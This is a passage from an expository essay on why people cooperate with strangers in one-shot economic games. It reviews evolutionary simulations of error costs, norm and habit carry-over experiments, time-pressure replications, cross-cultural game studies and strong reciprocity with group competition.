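Delton and colleagues then simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations to see whether such a bias would evolve. In each generation the computer paired the agents at random and gave each pair either a one-shot or a repeated donation game. Agents didn't know which game they had and saw only a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated games. The cue could mislead because its distributions in the two games overlapped. At the middle setting, with half of all games one-shot, an agent who always went with the more likely possibility was wrong 16% of the time. Agents who earned more left more offspring, which inherited their parent's decision rule with occasional small mutations.

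In one version, the agents worked out correctly which type of game was more likely, but their willingness to cooperate when they believed a game was one-shot could evolve over generations, starting near zero. The table gives some results for b = 3 and c = 1. The last column, which follows from the formula above, is the average gain from helping despite believing the game is one-shot. This gain rises as more of the other agents do the same.

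| Chance that a belief in a one-shot game is wrong | Average rounds in a repeated game | Cooperation despite that belief | Average gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 87% | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 16% | 10 | 96% | 1.40 to 1.86 |
| 7% | 10 | 47% | 0.12 to 0.20 |

In the last row, agents cooperated almost half the time although they were right about the game in 93% of cases. The gain from helping there was tiny compared with the 10-point baseline every agent received, so selection was weak. This may be why cooperation didn't rise further.

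In the other version, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the strength of evidence they needed to believe that a game was repeated could evolve. At first, they mistook one-shot games for repeated ones as often as the reverse, 16% of the time in each case at the middle setting. With similarly modest benefits, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot games and defect in only 1% of repeated ones.

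Delton and colleagues tried 750 combinations of settings, with b between 1.5 and 10, repeated games lasting between 2 and 100 rounds on average, and between 10% and 90% of games one-shot. One-shot cooperation evolved in most of them, and failed mainly where even repeated cooperation gained agents little. They reran them all with 5% of intended help failing by accident and with grim trigger in place of tit-for-tat, so that a single accident ended cooperation permanently. This made a substantial difference only when 90% of games were one-shot.

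How easily agents could tell the two types of game apart explained surprisingly little when motives evolved, only about 1% of the variation in results, while the length of repeated games explained a third. This may be partly because agents in that version could not take account of how sure they were, so one that was barely convinced a game was one-shot had to cooperate just as often as one with overwhelming evidence. Yet by the formula, with ten-round relationships and the middle setting for cues, the evidence is clear enough to make defecting better in about a third of one-shot games. When beliefs evolved, agents could respond to such evidence, and they defected in about 40% of one-shot games.

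In one-shot laboratory experiments, the experimenter tells people plainly that they will play only once. For someone who fully believes this, p is zero, and under the formula she has no reason to help. The error-cost argument can explain her cooperation only if people evolved to discount such assurances, or to follow a crude rule that does not depend on them.

### What happens after a first refusal

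The simulated agents had only two strategies, and an agent who defected in the first round had to keep defecting even when the game turned out to be repeated. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected in 2011 that real people can start cooperating late, or forgive someone who does. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues answered in *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011) that such flexibility would weaken selection for generosity but not reverse it.

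In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) tested this by rebuilding the version of the simulation where beliefs evolve and running it at 750 settings. These are nearly the same as the original 750, but his list has a continuation probability of 0.7 where the original has 0.8. He reproduced the original result with the original two strategies. When he replaced "always defect" with a repentant strategy that defects once and cooperates afterwards, one-shot cooperation became less common.

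In his third set of simulations, it almost disappeared at every setting. Of the agents who would otherwise have played tit-for-tat, 5% started with tit-for-two-tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. Agents who took a game to be one-shot played a more cautious repentant strategy. They defected in the first round, cooperated from the second round until their partner defected, and then defected forever.

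When a cautious player meets a tit-for-tat player, the tit-for-tat player answers the first-round defection with one of her own, which ends their cooperation and hurts both. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the first defection, and the two cooperate from the second round on. These forgiving players therefore earn more than tit-for-tat players and replace them. But once most players are forgiving, a first defection has no consequences, so cautious players take over. In the end, agents defected in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game was repeated.

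The next table shows how much depends on what happens after a first refusal. Ann again faces b = 3, c = 1 and n = 10, and her partner is certain to cooperate in the first round. If she refuses to cooperate in that round, she saves 1.

| After Ann's first refusal | Average loss if the game is repeated | Chance of repetition needed for helping to pay |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps defecting, and so does her partner | 18 | 5.6% |
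| She starts cooperating, and her partner retaliates once | 2.7 | 37% |
| She starts cooperating, and her partner overlooks the refusal | 0 | Helping first never pays |

In the second row, Ann helps in round two but her partner refuses to help her, so she earns −1 instead of the 2 she could have earned. A repeated game has a 90% chance of reaching round two, so the average loss is 2.7.

Zefferman also calculated how often first-round cooperation is stable when agents get no cue. Tit-for-tat is stable against "always defect" in about 87% of the 250 combinations of the remaining settings (he reports 85%, but his own condition gives 217 of the 250). It is stable against the simple repentant strategy in 64%, and it is stable against the forgiving and cautious strategies together in none.

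In these results, two cautious players who meet repeatedly still cooperate from the second round onwards, so they miss out on cooperation only in the first. But generosity towards someone new disappears, and that is exactly the behaviour Delton and colleagues wanted to explain.

Zefferman's test favoured cooperation by starting with agents who cooperated whenever they thought a game was repeated, although cooperation was probably rare at first among our real ancestors. He also removed an element of luck. In the original, each agent had only one partner in its lifetime, so when most games were one-shot, a poor strategy could spread just because the agents using it had drawn a very long game. In one example, 92% of agents played a single round while one pair played more than 500, more than all the others combined. Zefferman ran every simulation with ten partners per agent as well as with one,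 and the pattern was the same.

Delton and Krasnow replied that his first two sets of simulations confirmed their findings. In the third, and in a fourth that he added in the published version, defecting first is the best choice even for someone who is certain that the relationship will last. That person has no serious mistake to avoid, so their argument wouldn't predict one-shot cooperation. They also denied claiming that one-shot cooperation must evolve wherever relationships are long.

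This reply is logically sound, but it requires giving up the earlier claim that flexible strategies would leave the direction of selection unchanged, and it makes the explanation depend on how ancestral people reacted to a first refusal. The 2011 reply also justified leaving out hesitant strategies on the grounds that real people are generous on the first move. But that generosity is what needs explaining, so it can't also be a reason to exclude the strategies that compete with it.

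Raihani and Bshary conclude that only observation can settle whether a first refusal usually rules out later cooperation. There are common-sense reasons to expect either answer. People often excuse a single refusal, especially when the other person has an obvious reason for it, and the traveller could have apologised at his interview. But people in the simulations had to keep playing with the same partner, whereas a real stranger whom Ann turns away can find somebody else. She then loses the whole relationship even if he bears her no grudge, so the freedom to choose partners would undo much of the benefit of being forgiven.

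### A mind built for a smaller world

The error-cost argument is one version of the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that one-shot cooperation is left over from a psychology that evolved when people lived in small groups and met the same individuals repeatedly. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who reject it, call it the "big mistake" hypothesis. Its supporters point to other evolved tendencies that suit the past better than the present. People are more prone to phobias of snakes than of cars, and they eat more sugar and fat than is good for them. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, add that men are attracted to women who use contraception. They argue that cooperation in an anonymous experiment is no better evidence against reciprocity than this attraction is against the view that sexual attraction evolved for reproduction.

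The simple form of the hypothesis assumes that people never evolved a way of dealing with single anonymous encounters because they hardly ever had any. The error-cost argument assumes that people did meet strangers but could not be sure which of them they would see again. Evidence against the simple form therefore doesn't necessarily count against the error-cost argument.

Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich made the best-known case against the mismatch hypothesis in 2003. Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein defended the hypothesis in 2006, and researchers have argued over much the same questions since.

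### Did ancestral people meet strangers?

Fehr and Henrich argued that hunter-gatherers had dealings with people they would not see again. Raihani and Bshary agree that they probably had some, for example through trade and feuds with other groups. Delton and colleagues think such encounters were very rare. The lowest rate in their simulations was 10% of all interactions, and they think even that is probably ten times too high for people who lived in bands.

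Nobody can count these encounters now, but the error-cost argument can hold even with many of them. With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 10, Ann should help strangers even if nine out of ten never return, provided that more than 56% of them open by cooperating. The rarity of these encounters matters more if partners forgive. If partners retaliate only once, more than a third of strangers must return for Ann to benefit from helping them all.

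A chance meeting is also evidence that another will follow. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013) simulated this in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again*. Where people are today partly predicts where they will be tomorrow, so someone we have just met is more likely than a random member of the population to meet us again. This was presumably truer when everyone travelled on foot than it is now in places like airports.

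### Do people distinguish single from repeated encounters?

People clearly adjust their cooperation to the chance of meeting again, and Raihani and Bshary note that even fish do this. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to changing partners, the groups stopped cooperating at once. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't recognise a one-shot game.

People's ability to distinguish one-shot from repeated games is less of a problem for the error-cost argument, because the simulated agents distinguished them too. When their beliefs evolved, the agents cooperated in 99% of repeated games and about 60% of one-shot ones. The argument predicts that people will cooperate too readily when another round is unlikely, but will seldom make the opposite mistake of defecting when one is likely.

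The experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, in which people played against a grim-trigger program, allows a rough check of whether people are biased towards cooperation. When the probability of another round was 0.1, opening with cooperation was a mistake, and 9.5% of people made it. When the probability was 0.7, defecting at once was a mistake, and 24% made it. Both mistakes lost players a roughly similar number of points (40 for cooperating throughout at 0.1, and 60 for defecting at 0.7), so if anything, people leaned towards defection. But they knew the exact chance of another round and were playing against a computer, so a bias that evolved for dealing with people may not have shown up.

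Most participants say they believe the experimenter's assurance that the encounter is one-shot. Delton and colleagues accept that this looks like a problem for their explanation, but doubt that it is decisive. What someone says she believes can differ from what guides her behaviour. She may be reacting, without being aware of it, to signs of a continuing relationship, such as knowing that the other players belong to her own community.

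They cited two findings to show that such signs can outweigh what the experimenter says. Giving drops in the double-blind dictator game, and pictures of eyes supposedly make people more generous. But the effect of eyes has not held up, and the double-blind procedure changes how secret the giving is, not the chance of meeting again.

The hypothesis is difficult to refute because it explains cooperation by a belief that people don't know they have. It still has some testable consequences. People should help strangers more when a lasting relationship with them would be valuable, or when the strangers look or sound as if they live nearby, even if the experimenter rules out another meeting. They should also cooperate more when mutual help brings larger gains. Gächter and colleagues did find slightly more one-shot cooperation when the gains were larger, but people who simply care about the other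 player would also cooperate more in those games.

People also contribute in one-shot public goods games, which is a further difficulty for the mismatch hypothesis. Zefferman points out that direct reciprocity works poorly in groups of more than two, because a player can't withhold help from one defector without also hurting everyone else. Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that people apply a psychology for pairs to groups where it doesn't fit, but they then have to assume this mistake in addition to that of treating one-shot encounters as repeated.

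### Does experience remove the effect?

Cooperation often declines when people play many rounds with changing partners, as it did in the groups Duffy and Ochs studied. If people cooperated because they couldn't absorb the fact that each encounter was separate, practice shouldn't reduce cooperation so much.

A decline doesn't show what they learned, however. In the formula above, cooperation depends on s as well as p. Suppose Ann still feels that there is a 10% chance of meeting each partner again. With the usual numbers, she should help as long as she expects more than 56% of strangers to open by cooperating. After meeting several defectors she may expect only 40% to do so, and then she should stop, although her sense of how likely she is to meet them again hasn't changed. A cleaner test would let people play many one-shot games without telling them what their partners chose. If cooperation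 still fell, disappointment with other players couldn't be the reason. (A better understanding of the payoffs still could, so the experimenters would need to check for that too.)

Raihani and Bshary cite work by David Rand and colleagues suggesting that people bring rules of thumb from daily life into the laboratory and can quickly adapt them to its conditions. These rules could still have evolved, since people may be born with a tendency to help that experience can change. But people may also have learned them from the society they grew up in, which is Zefferman's preferred explanation for one-shot cooperation. He argues that repeated games have so many equilibria that a person does better to adopt her group's norm than to start with a fixed tendency to cooperate.

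## Norms and habits carried over from everyday life

Zefferman suggests that people learn how to treat strangers from the society they live in. If so, someone playing a one-shot game may still follow the rule that serves her in her usual, repeated dealings. Her behaviour in the game should then depend on where she has lived, and it should change if her usual dealings change.

### What a norm is and how to measure one

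*The Grammar of Society* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, defines social norms by people's expectations. On her account, a rule is a norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Someone with a habit acts without considering anyone's expectations, while someone with a moral conviction would act on it even if nobody else did.

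The two expectations can conflict. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) told people in a dictator game what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants thought one should do, or both. When the two conflicted, what others had done influenced people more.

Asking people what is right isn't enough to measure a norm, because they can give a flattering answer and lose nothing by it. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) described a game to participants, had them rate how socially appropriate each possible choice was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. Participants therefore had the best chance of being paid if they reported what they thought others would say, whatever their own opinion.

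Krupka and Weber used this method on two versions of the dictator game. In the first, the dictator started with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the second, both started with $5 and the dictator could give or take. The possible final amounts were the same, but participants rated taking the other player's $5 as worse than keeping the whole $10. Dictators in the second version also left the other player with more. Someone who cared only about the final amounts would have no reason to treat the two versions differently.

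People also differ in how much they care about following rules. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) had participants steer a figure across a screen past several traffic lights. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green. Waiting used up the participants' money, and there was no penalty for walking through a red light. Those who waited longer went on to give more in a dictator game and return more in a trust game. In a repeated public goods game, groups made up of rule-followers kept up their contributions, while contributions fell in groups of rule-breakers.

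Nobody benefits when a person makes a figure on a screen wait at a red light, so generosity can't explain why people did it. But a wish to please the experimenter could explain it, and might also have made people give more in the games that followed.

### Creating habits in the laboratory

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether habits carry over to one-shot games by first giving people new experience. In a Harvard laboratory, 96 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. For some, each game was likely to continue after each round, so cooperation could be worthwhile. For the others, most games ended after one round, and cooperation could not have been worthwhile even under grim trigger, the strategy of never cooperating again once a partner defects. Everyone then played four kinds of one-shot game, without learning the results of one before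 playing the next.

| | Long games first | Short games first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round (δ) | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Payoffs T, R, P, S | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 6, 4, 1, 0 |
| δ needed for cooperation under grim trigger | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Practice | 53 rounds in 10 games | 51 rounds in 45 games |
| Share given in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |

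People who had played long games gave more than twice as much in the dictator game as those who had played short games. They weren't richer, because the experimenters had given the short-game group a larger starting sum to even out earnings. They did expect more of others in the trust game, where they thought partners would return 48 of 150 points on average, compared with 33 in the short-game group. But a dictator's payoff doesn't depend on what the recipient does, so such expectations can't explain the difference in gifts.

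Dictators might still have thought that the recipients, who had taken part in the same session, didn't deserve much. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had played no earlier games. Gifts averaged 27.4% after long games and 16.5% after short ones.

The experiment had no group that skipped the practice, so it doesn't show whether long games made people more generous or short games made them less so. The second seems more likely, because dictators in ordinary laboratory games give about 28%, which is close to what people gave after long games and well above what they gave after short ones. If this rough comparison is right, people arrived with a habit of sharing, and about fifty rounds of mostly single encounters weakened it. But a tendency that changes so quickly may not be much of a habit, and participants may simply have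 formed an impression of how people behave in this setting. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, cites this experiment among others as evidence that norms change too quickly to be the stable features of whole groups that some theories require.

### Does enforcement carry over too?

Outside the laboratory, people often cooperate because police, courts or employers would punish them if they didn't. The threat of punishment may not make them more generous elsewhere. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that parents at Israeli day-care centres picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

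Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms* (2017), first asked 707 Americans how much confidence they had in the police and courts. Those with more confidence gave slightly more in a dictator game, and a second survey of 1,705 people found the same. The relationship was statistically reliable but accounted for less than 1% of the differences in giving.

They then ran an experiment with 516 people, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. In some groups, each player had between a 5% and 20% chance per round of being inspected and fined 1.5 points for each point she had held back. Even at 20%, the expected fine was only 0.3 points per point held back, less than the 0.5 or more she gained by keeping it, so a selfish player should still have contributed nothing. Yet inspections raised average contributions from 46% to about 83% of what players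 could give, and a 5% chance worked as well as a 20% chance.

Afterwards, everyone played a dictator game with someone new. People from groups with inspections gave 32.4%, and those from groups without them gave 25.3%. The difference was larger (36.8% against 25.2%) when the dictator game came right after the public goods game. When a game about punishment came between them, the difference shrank to less than three percentage points and was no longer significant, so the effect may not last long.

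Stagnaro and colleagues used the punishment game to test whether the inspections had taught people a norm of cooperation or only a habit of giving. In this game, a participant could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. People who had learned a norm should have been more willing to punish those who broke it, but a habit of giving alone would not make them punish more. Participants spent 28.4% of the available money on punishment after inspections and 25.6% without them, which was not a significant difference. This favours habit, but in a similar test by Peysakhovich and Rand with 122 people, those who had played long games were more likely to punish selfishness. The two experiments used different games to create the habit, so it is hard to say which result would hold more widely.

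A later experiment by Florian Engl and colleagues (2021) supports carry-over but doesn't settle this point. As the American Economic Association describes it, participants played two public goods games at once. When one game had a compulsory minimum contribution, people also contributed more in the other, where no rule applied. They had become more willing to cooperate and more optimistic that others would, but they didn't trust each other more in a later trust game.

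### The social heuristics hypothesis

David Rand and his collaborators explain these effects with the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people turn whatever usually works in their daily lives into an automatic response, or heuristic. Someone used to cooperative dealings therefore feels an impulse to cooperate in a one-shot game. If she stops to think, she may realise that defecting would earn her more, so thinking can reduce her cooperation but should not increase it. Someone used to being cheated will defect whether or not she stops to think.

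Bear and Rand (2016) built an evolutionary model of this idea in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, and Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restated and extended it in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*. A share p of encounters have future consequences, which the model represents by giving both players 0 whenever one defects on the other. The rest are one-shot donation games. Agents can act on intuition, without knowing which kind of encounter they are in, or deliberate to find out. Deliberating lowers their payoff by an amount that varies at random from one encounter to the next.

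Suppose the other agents cooperate by intuition. An agent who cooperates without thinking gains b − c from doing so in encounters with consequences, and loses c by doing so in one-shot games. It does better than an agent who defects without thinking if

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to p > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of encounters must have consequences.

The only advantage of deliberating is that the agent can then defect in one-shot games. This saves c in a share 1 − p of encounters, so an agent should deliberate whenever the cost is below c(1 − p). If p is 0.6, this limit is 0.4. If the cost of deliberating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, agents deliberate 40% of the time. They therefore cooperate in all encounters with consequences and in 60% of one-shot games. (Defecting without ever deliberating is also stable, whatever p is, so the model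 does not explain how cooperation started.)

Bear and colleagues also considered agents whose deliberation is sometimes wrong. If most encounters have consequences, an agent that deliberates may defect by mistake and lose a valuable partner. It can do better by cooperating without deliberating, for much the same reason that Delton's agents helped people they probably would not meet again.

In the original model, selection never favours the reverse strategy of defecting by intuition and deliberating in order to cooperate when cooperating benefits the agent. Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) that this result depends on assuming that all deliberation costs within a range are equally likely. If the costs cluster around a typical value, the reverse strategy can evolve too.

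For example, suppose 35% of encounters have consequences, and deliberating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 in 80% of encounters and by far more in the rest. Everyone else deliberates when the loss is 0.5 and otherwise defects. An agent that deliberates then meets a cooperator in an encounter with consequences 28% of the time (0.35 × 0.8). It gains 2 each time, or 0.56 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it loses by deliberating. If it cooperated without deliberating, it would gain the same 0.56 but lose 1 in each of the 65% of encounters that are one-shot, or 0.65 on average. The agent therefore does better to defect when deliberating would lower its payoff by far more than 0.5.

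With evenly spread costs, this arrangement is unstable. If slightly fewer agents deliberate, there are fewer cooperators to find, so deliberating is less useful and still fewer agents do it. Jagau's summary in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* describes another possibility, in which agents wait to see whether a game is repeated instead of deliberating about it. Such agents resemble the cautious players in Zefferman's simulations. We therefore can't predict from evolutionary theory whether people's first impulse will be kind or selfish, and can only find out through experiments.

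### Does haste make people cooperate?

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people contributed more to a public goods game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. In 2016 Rand pooled 51 experiments, with 15,850 participants, that used time pressure, distraction, tiredness or instructions to encourage intuition. Cooperation was about six percentage points higher when people relied on intuition. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* reports that the effect appeared only where selfishness was always the best option, as the hypothesis predicts.

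The time-pressure result has a flaw. About half of the participants in the 2012 experiments failed to respond in time, and the main analysis excluded those who broke the time limits. Suppose time pressure has no effect, but half of all people decide quickly and give 70%, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%. Under time pressure, the slow deciders miss the deadline, so the analysis counts only the quick ones and finds an average of 70%. Nearly everyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the average in the group told to wait is 60%. The exclusions alone would produce a ten-point difference.

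Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories, using data from 3,596 people. Rand advised on the design. Participants played in groups of four with $4 each, and the experimenters doubled whatever participants contributed. In the time-pressure condition, 65.9% of people missed the deadline.

| Difference in contributions, time pressure minus delay | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
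|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to each condition | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who obeyed the time limits | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

Selection can distort the comparison in the second row, which looks like a successful replication. The first row avoids that problem and shows no effect. It could still understate the effect of time pressure on people who do decide quickly, since most participants didn't.

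A meta-analysis published in 2020 covered all the main ways of encouraging intuition, in 82 experiments with 29,315 people. It counted participants whether or not they had followed the instructions. Cooperation was 2.19 percentage points higher when intuition was encouraged, but without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, the difference was one point and not statistically significant. It was 0.79 points in the preregistered studies. An experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect.

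Rand objected that the null result came from leaving out games in which players move one after the other, and that experiments in which more people follow the instructions would find larger effects. But the difference stayed small and insignificant when the meta-analysis included such games, and studies with better compliance did not find noticeably larger effects. The six emotion experiments don't clearly support the hypothesis either, because telling people to follow their emotions may make them think about compassion or hint at what the experimenter hopes to see.

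Some experiments found the opposite. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that people became more selfish under extreme time pressure, and suggests that they need a moment's thought to recognise that an unfamiliar game resembles something they know. This is possible, but a theory in which mild time pressure makes people kinder and extreme pressure makes them more selfish can fit almost any result.

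The failure of the time-pressure experiments is evidence against the claim that people cooperate automatically and choose selfishly when they deliberate. Everyday habits could still carry over, because people can also apply a familiar rule slowly and deliberately. Peysakhovich and Rand did find that practice had a clear effect only on people who made mistakes in a short test of careful thinking. But only 31 people made no mistakes, and the two groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways.

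### Games in small-scale societies

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) looked for carry-over from everyday life by running the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40% and 50%.

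Responses to offers also differed. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer, however low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders often rejected those offers. Henrich and colleagues connected this with local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift obligates the receiver to the giver. The generous offers in Lamalera may reflect the elaborate rules people there use to divide whales.

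The clearest case involved a public goods game among the Orma, herders in Kenya. Players likened it to *harambee*, a local custom in which households contribute money to build something like a school, and began calling it the *harambee* game. On average, they contributed 58% of their endowment. They seem to have treated the game as a familiar kind of situation and followed the rule they associated with it.

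Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma under two names, with identical payoffs. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about a third in the "Wall Street Game". The name could have changed both what players thought was appropriate and what they expected the other player to do.

Across the 15 societies, average offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where they gained more from working with others outside their families. These two factors accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers, but that figure is imprecise because it is based on only 15 societies and on the researchers' own rankings of them. Within a society, people who were more involved in markets did not make noticeably higher offers. This fits a shared norm better than a personal habit, since a habit should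 be strongest in those who practise it most.

In a second project, Henrich and colleagues (2010) measured market integration more directly, as the share of their food that households bought. Average gifts in a dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% and were higher where people bought more of their food. As Stagnaro and colleagues point out, such correlations don't show which causes which. Markets may teach people to treat strangers fairly, but people who already do so may also find it easier to build markets.

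### Why modern societies look alike

Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues (2022) reached a very different conclusion from much more data. They combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies in which strangers played prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and similar games. After they adjusted for differences in how researchers had run the studies, cooperation varied very little between societies. None of the factors they tested, including the rule of law, trust and religion, explained the remaining variation. A comparison of 514 studies across the United States had similar results.

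Both sets of results can be right, partly because the societies in the second set differ much less from one another. Henrich and colleagues estimated in 2010 that gifts in the dictator game rise by about 23 percentage points from a society that buys no food and has no world religion to one that buys all its food and has a world religion. For two industrial countries where people buy 90% and 98% of their food, this would predict a difference of less than two points. Differences in payments, instructions and participants, many of whom are university students, would easily hide such a small gap.

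Some games may also remind people of everyday life more than others. Dividing a windfall may remind them of local customs about sharing meat or accepting gifts, which vary widely, while a prisoner's dilemma with options labelled A and B may not remind them of anything in particular.

Qirko adds that people outside the laboratory rarely meet a complete stranger. They can infer something from a person's uniform, occupation or age group about how she is likely to behave and what others expect of her. Two societies could therefore have quite different rules for treating shopkeepers, soldiers and guests, while their members behave alike in a game that removes all these clues.

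The lack of any relationship with the rule of law is harder for the carry-over account to explain, because the account predicts that good legal institutions make people more cooperative, and these institutions vary a great deal among modern countries. The effect may be too small to detect, as the weak correlation among Americans suggests. Family, school and work may also teach people to cooperate in nearly every modern society, even where the courts are bad. But if cooperation with strangers is about equally common everywhere, an inborn tendency would explain that just as well.

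## Strong reciprocity and competition between groups

Ernst Fehr, Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis, Robert Boyd and others argue that people are strong reciprocators, who reward cooperators and punish defectors even when doing so leaves them worse off in the long run. On this view, people cooperate in anonymous one-shot games because they think it is right, even if they know they won't meet the other player again. These researchers think strong reciprocators exist because groups with many of them did better than groups with few. If so, and if people everywhere are born with a tendency to help strangers, that tendency need not be a mistake left over from a time when people usually met again.

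*Reciprocity* (Guala, 2012) divides strong reciprocity into two parts. Positive strong reciprocity means cooperating with a cooperator even when exploiting him would bring a larger gain. Negative strong reciprocity, the subject of the best-known experiments, means punishing a defector even when ignoring him would leave the punisher better off.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In half of the rounds, players could see what each other member had contributed and pay to reduce that member's earnings. When group members changed at random every round, players contributed an average of about 19% of their tokens without this punishment and 58% with it.

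Those players could still meet again by chance. In a second experiment, Fehr and Gächter (2002) arranged 240 students so that nobody met the same person twice. Taking 3 units from someone cost the punisher 1, and the punisher could not benefit if that person then behaved better. Still, 84% of the students punished at least once in six rounds, and 34% did so more than five times. In about three quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, roughly three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. About the same share contributed 5 or less in the last round without it.

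Punishment also reduces the group's total earnings, by four units for every unit spent on it. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported in 2008 that groups with punishment earned less than groups without it over 10 rounds, but more over 50, once the threat alone was usually enough to sustain contributions. In some cities, people also punish generous contributors, and then contributions hardly rise.

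### How punishers could survive

Disciplining a free-rider benefits everyone in the group, but the punisher alone bears the burden. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and theorists call the temptation to leave it to others the second-order dilemma. Guala notes that emotions or internalised norms could make people punish without calculating, but natural selection should still favour those who cooperate and let others do the punishing.

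Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Peter Richerson pointed out in 2003 that this disadvantage can become very small when defectors are rare. Suppose a punisher's payoff falls by 0.1 for each defector in her group. With 20 defectors, she gets 2 less than a cooperator who never punishes. With one defector she gets 0.1 less, and with none the two are equal. In a group without punishment, by contrast, a cooperator gets c less than a defector however many defectors there are. Once punishers are common, even weak competition between groups might therefore preserve them.

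Their argument also needs competition between groups to explain why people so often punish free-riders and not, say, innovators. Punishment can enforce almost any rule, and Guala gives the example of a community whose aggressive moralists prevent it from adopting a better way of doing things. Competition can explain the pattern if groups with useful rules replace groups with harmful ones.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

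Guala distinguishes a narrow reading of the experiments, on which they measure a motive, from a wide reading, on which they reproduce the process that keeps people cooperating in real communities. He accepts that the narrow reading may be right but argues that the wide one lacks evidence. He says anthropologists have not shown that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through punishment that requires a sacrifice from the punisher. Historians who study shared resources usually find institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the sacrifice each person makes, and prolong the relationships people want to protect.

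Some field evidence has since narrowed the gap. Sarah Mathew and Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana, herders in Kenya, beat or fine men who desert a cattle raid or behave like cowards in one. But the community agrees on these punishments first, whereas the students each punished on their own. In 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had assistants break everyday rules in an Athens metro station, for instance by littering. Only a minority of passengers rebuked them, and a survey suggested that others kept quiet for fear of retaliation, which was impossible in the 2002 experiment.

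So Guala's objection is a strong one against the claim that individual punishers hold societies together, but it is weaker against strong reciprocity as an explanation of one-shot cooperation, which requires only that people have the motive. Guala himself says that positive and negative reciprocity may work differently, so finding little punishment doesn't show that people lack a disposition to cooperate.

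### Do groups differ enough?

An older difficulty with the group-competition argument is that selfish members do better than cooperative ones within any group. Cooperation can therefore spread only if groups differ in how cooperative they are, and the more cooperative groups outcompete the others by enough to offset the selfish members' advantage.

Suppose each cooperator gives up c to provide b to someone else in her group. Let F be the amount by which a cooperator is more likely than a defector to have a cooperator as a groupmate. F is also the share of all variation in the population that lies between groups. It is 0 if all groups have the same mixture, and 1 if every group consists entirely of one type. A cooperator can expect Fb more help than a defector, so cooperation spreads only if

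F > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a third of the variation must lie between groups. (This assumes that successful groups can grow. If they can't, cooperators compete with each other for the same places and the condition is stricter.)

Migration quickly reduces F. Suppose a third of each group leaves every generation, and random newcomers from the whole population replace them. A group that starts with 30 percentage points more cooperators than average is 20 points above average after one generation, 13 after two and less than one after nine.

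One reply from defenders of group competition is that the relevant differences are cultural. Migrants bring their genes but may adopt local customs, so groups can stay culturally distinct even when they mix genetically. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that differences between neighbouring countries account for about 8% of the cultural variation among their people, compared with about 0.5% of the genetic variation. By the rule above, though, even 8% is enough only if b is more than 12 times c. Another reply is that b can be that large relative to c. If a few more brave members decide whether a group survives a war, each of them greatly benefits the others. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles showed in simulations in 2007 that generosity within groups and hostility between them could evolve together in this way. Researchers still disagree about how often ancestral groups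 fought and how many people died.

### Repetition and group competition together

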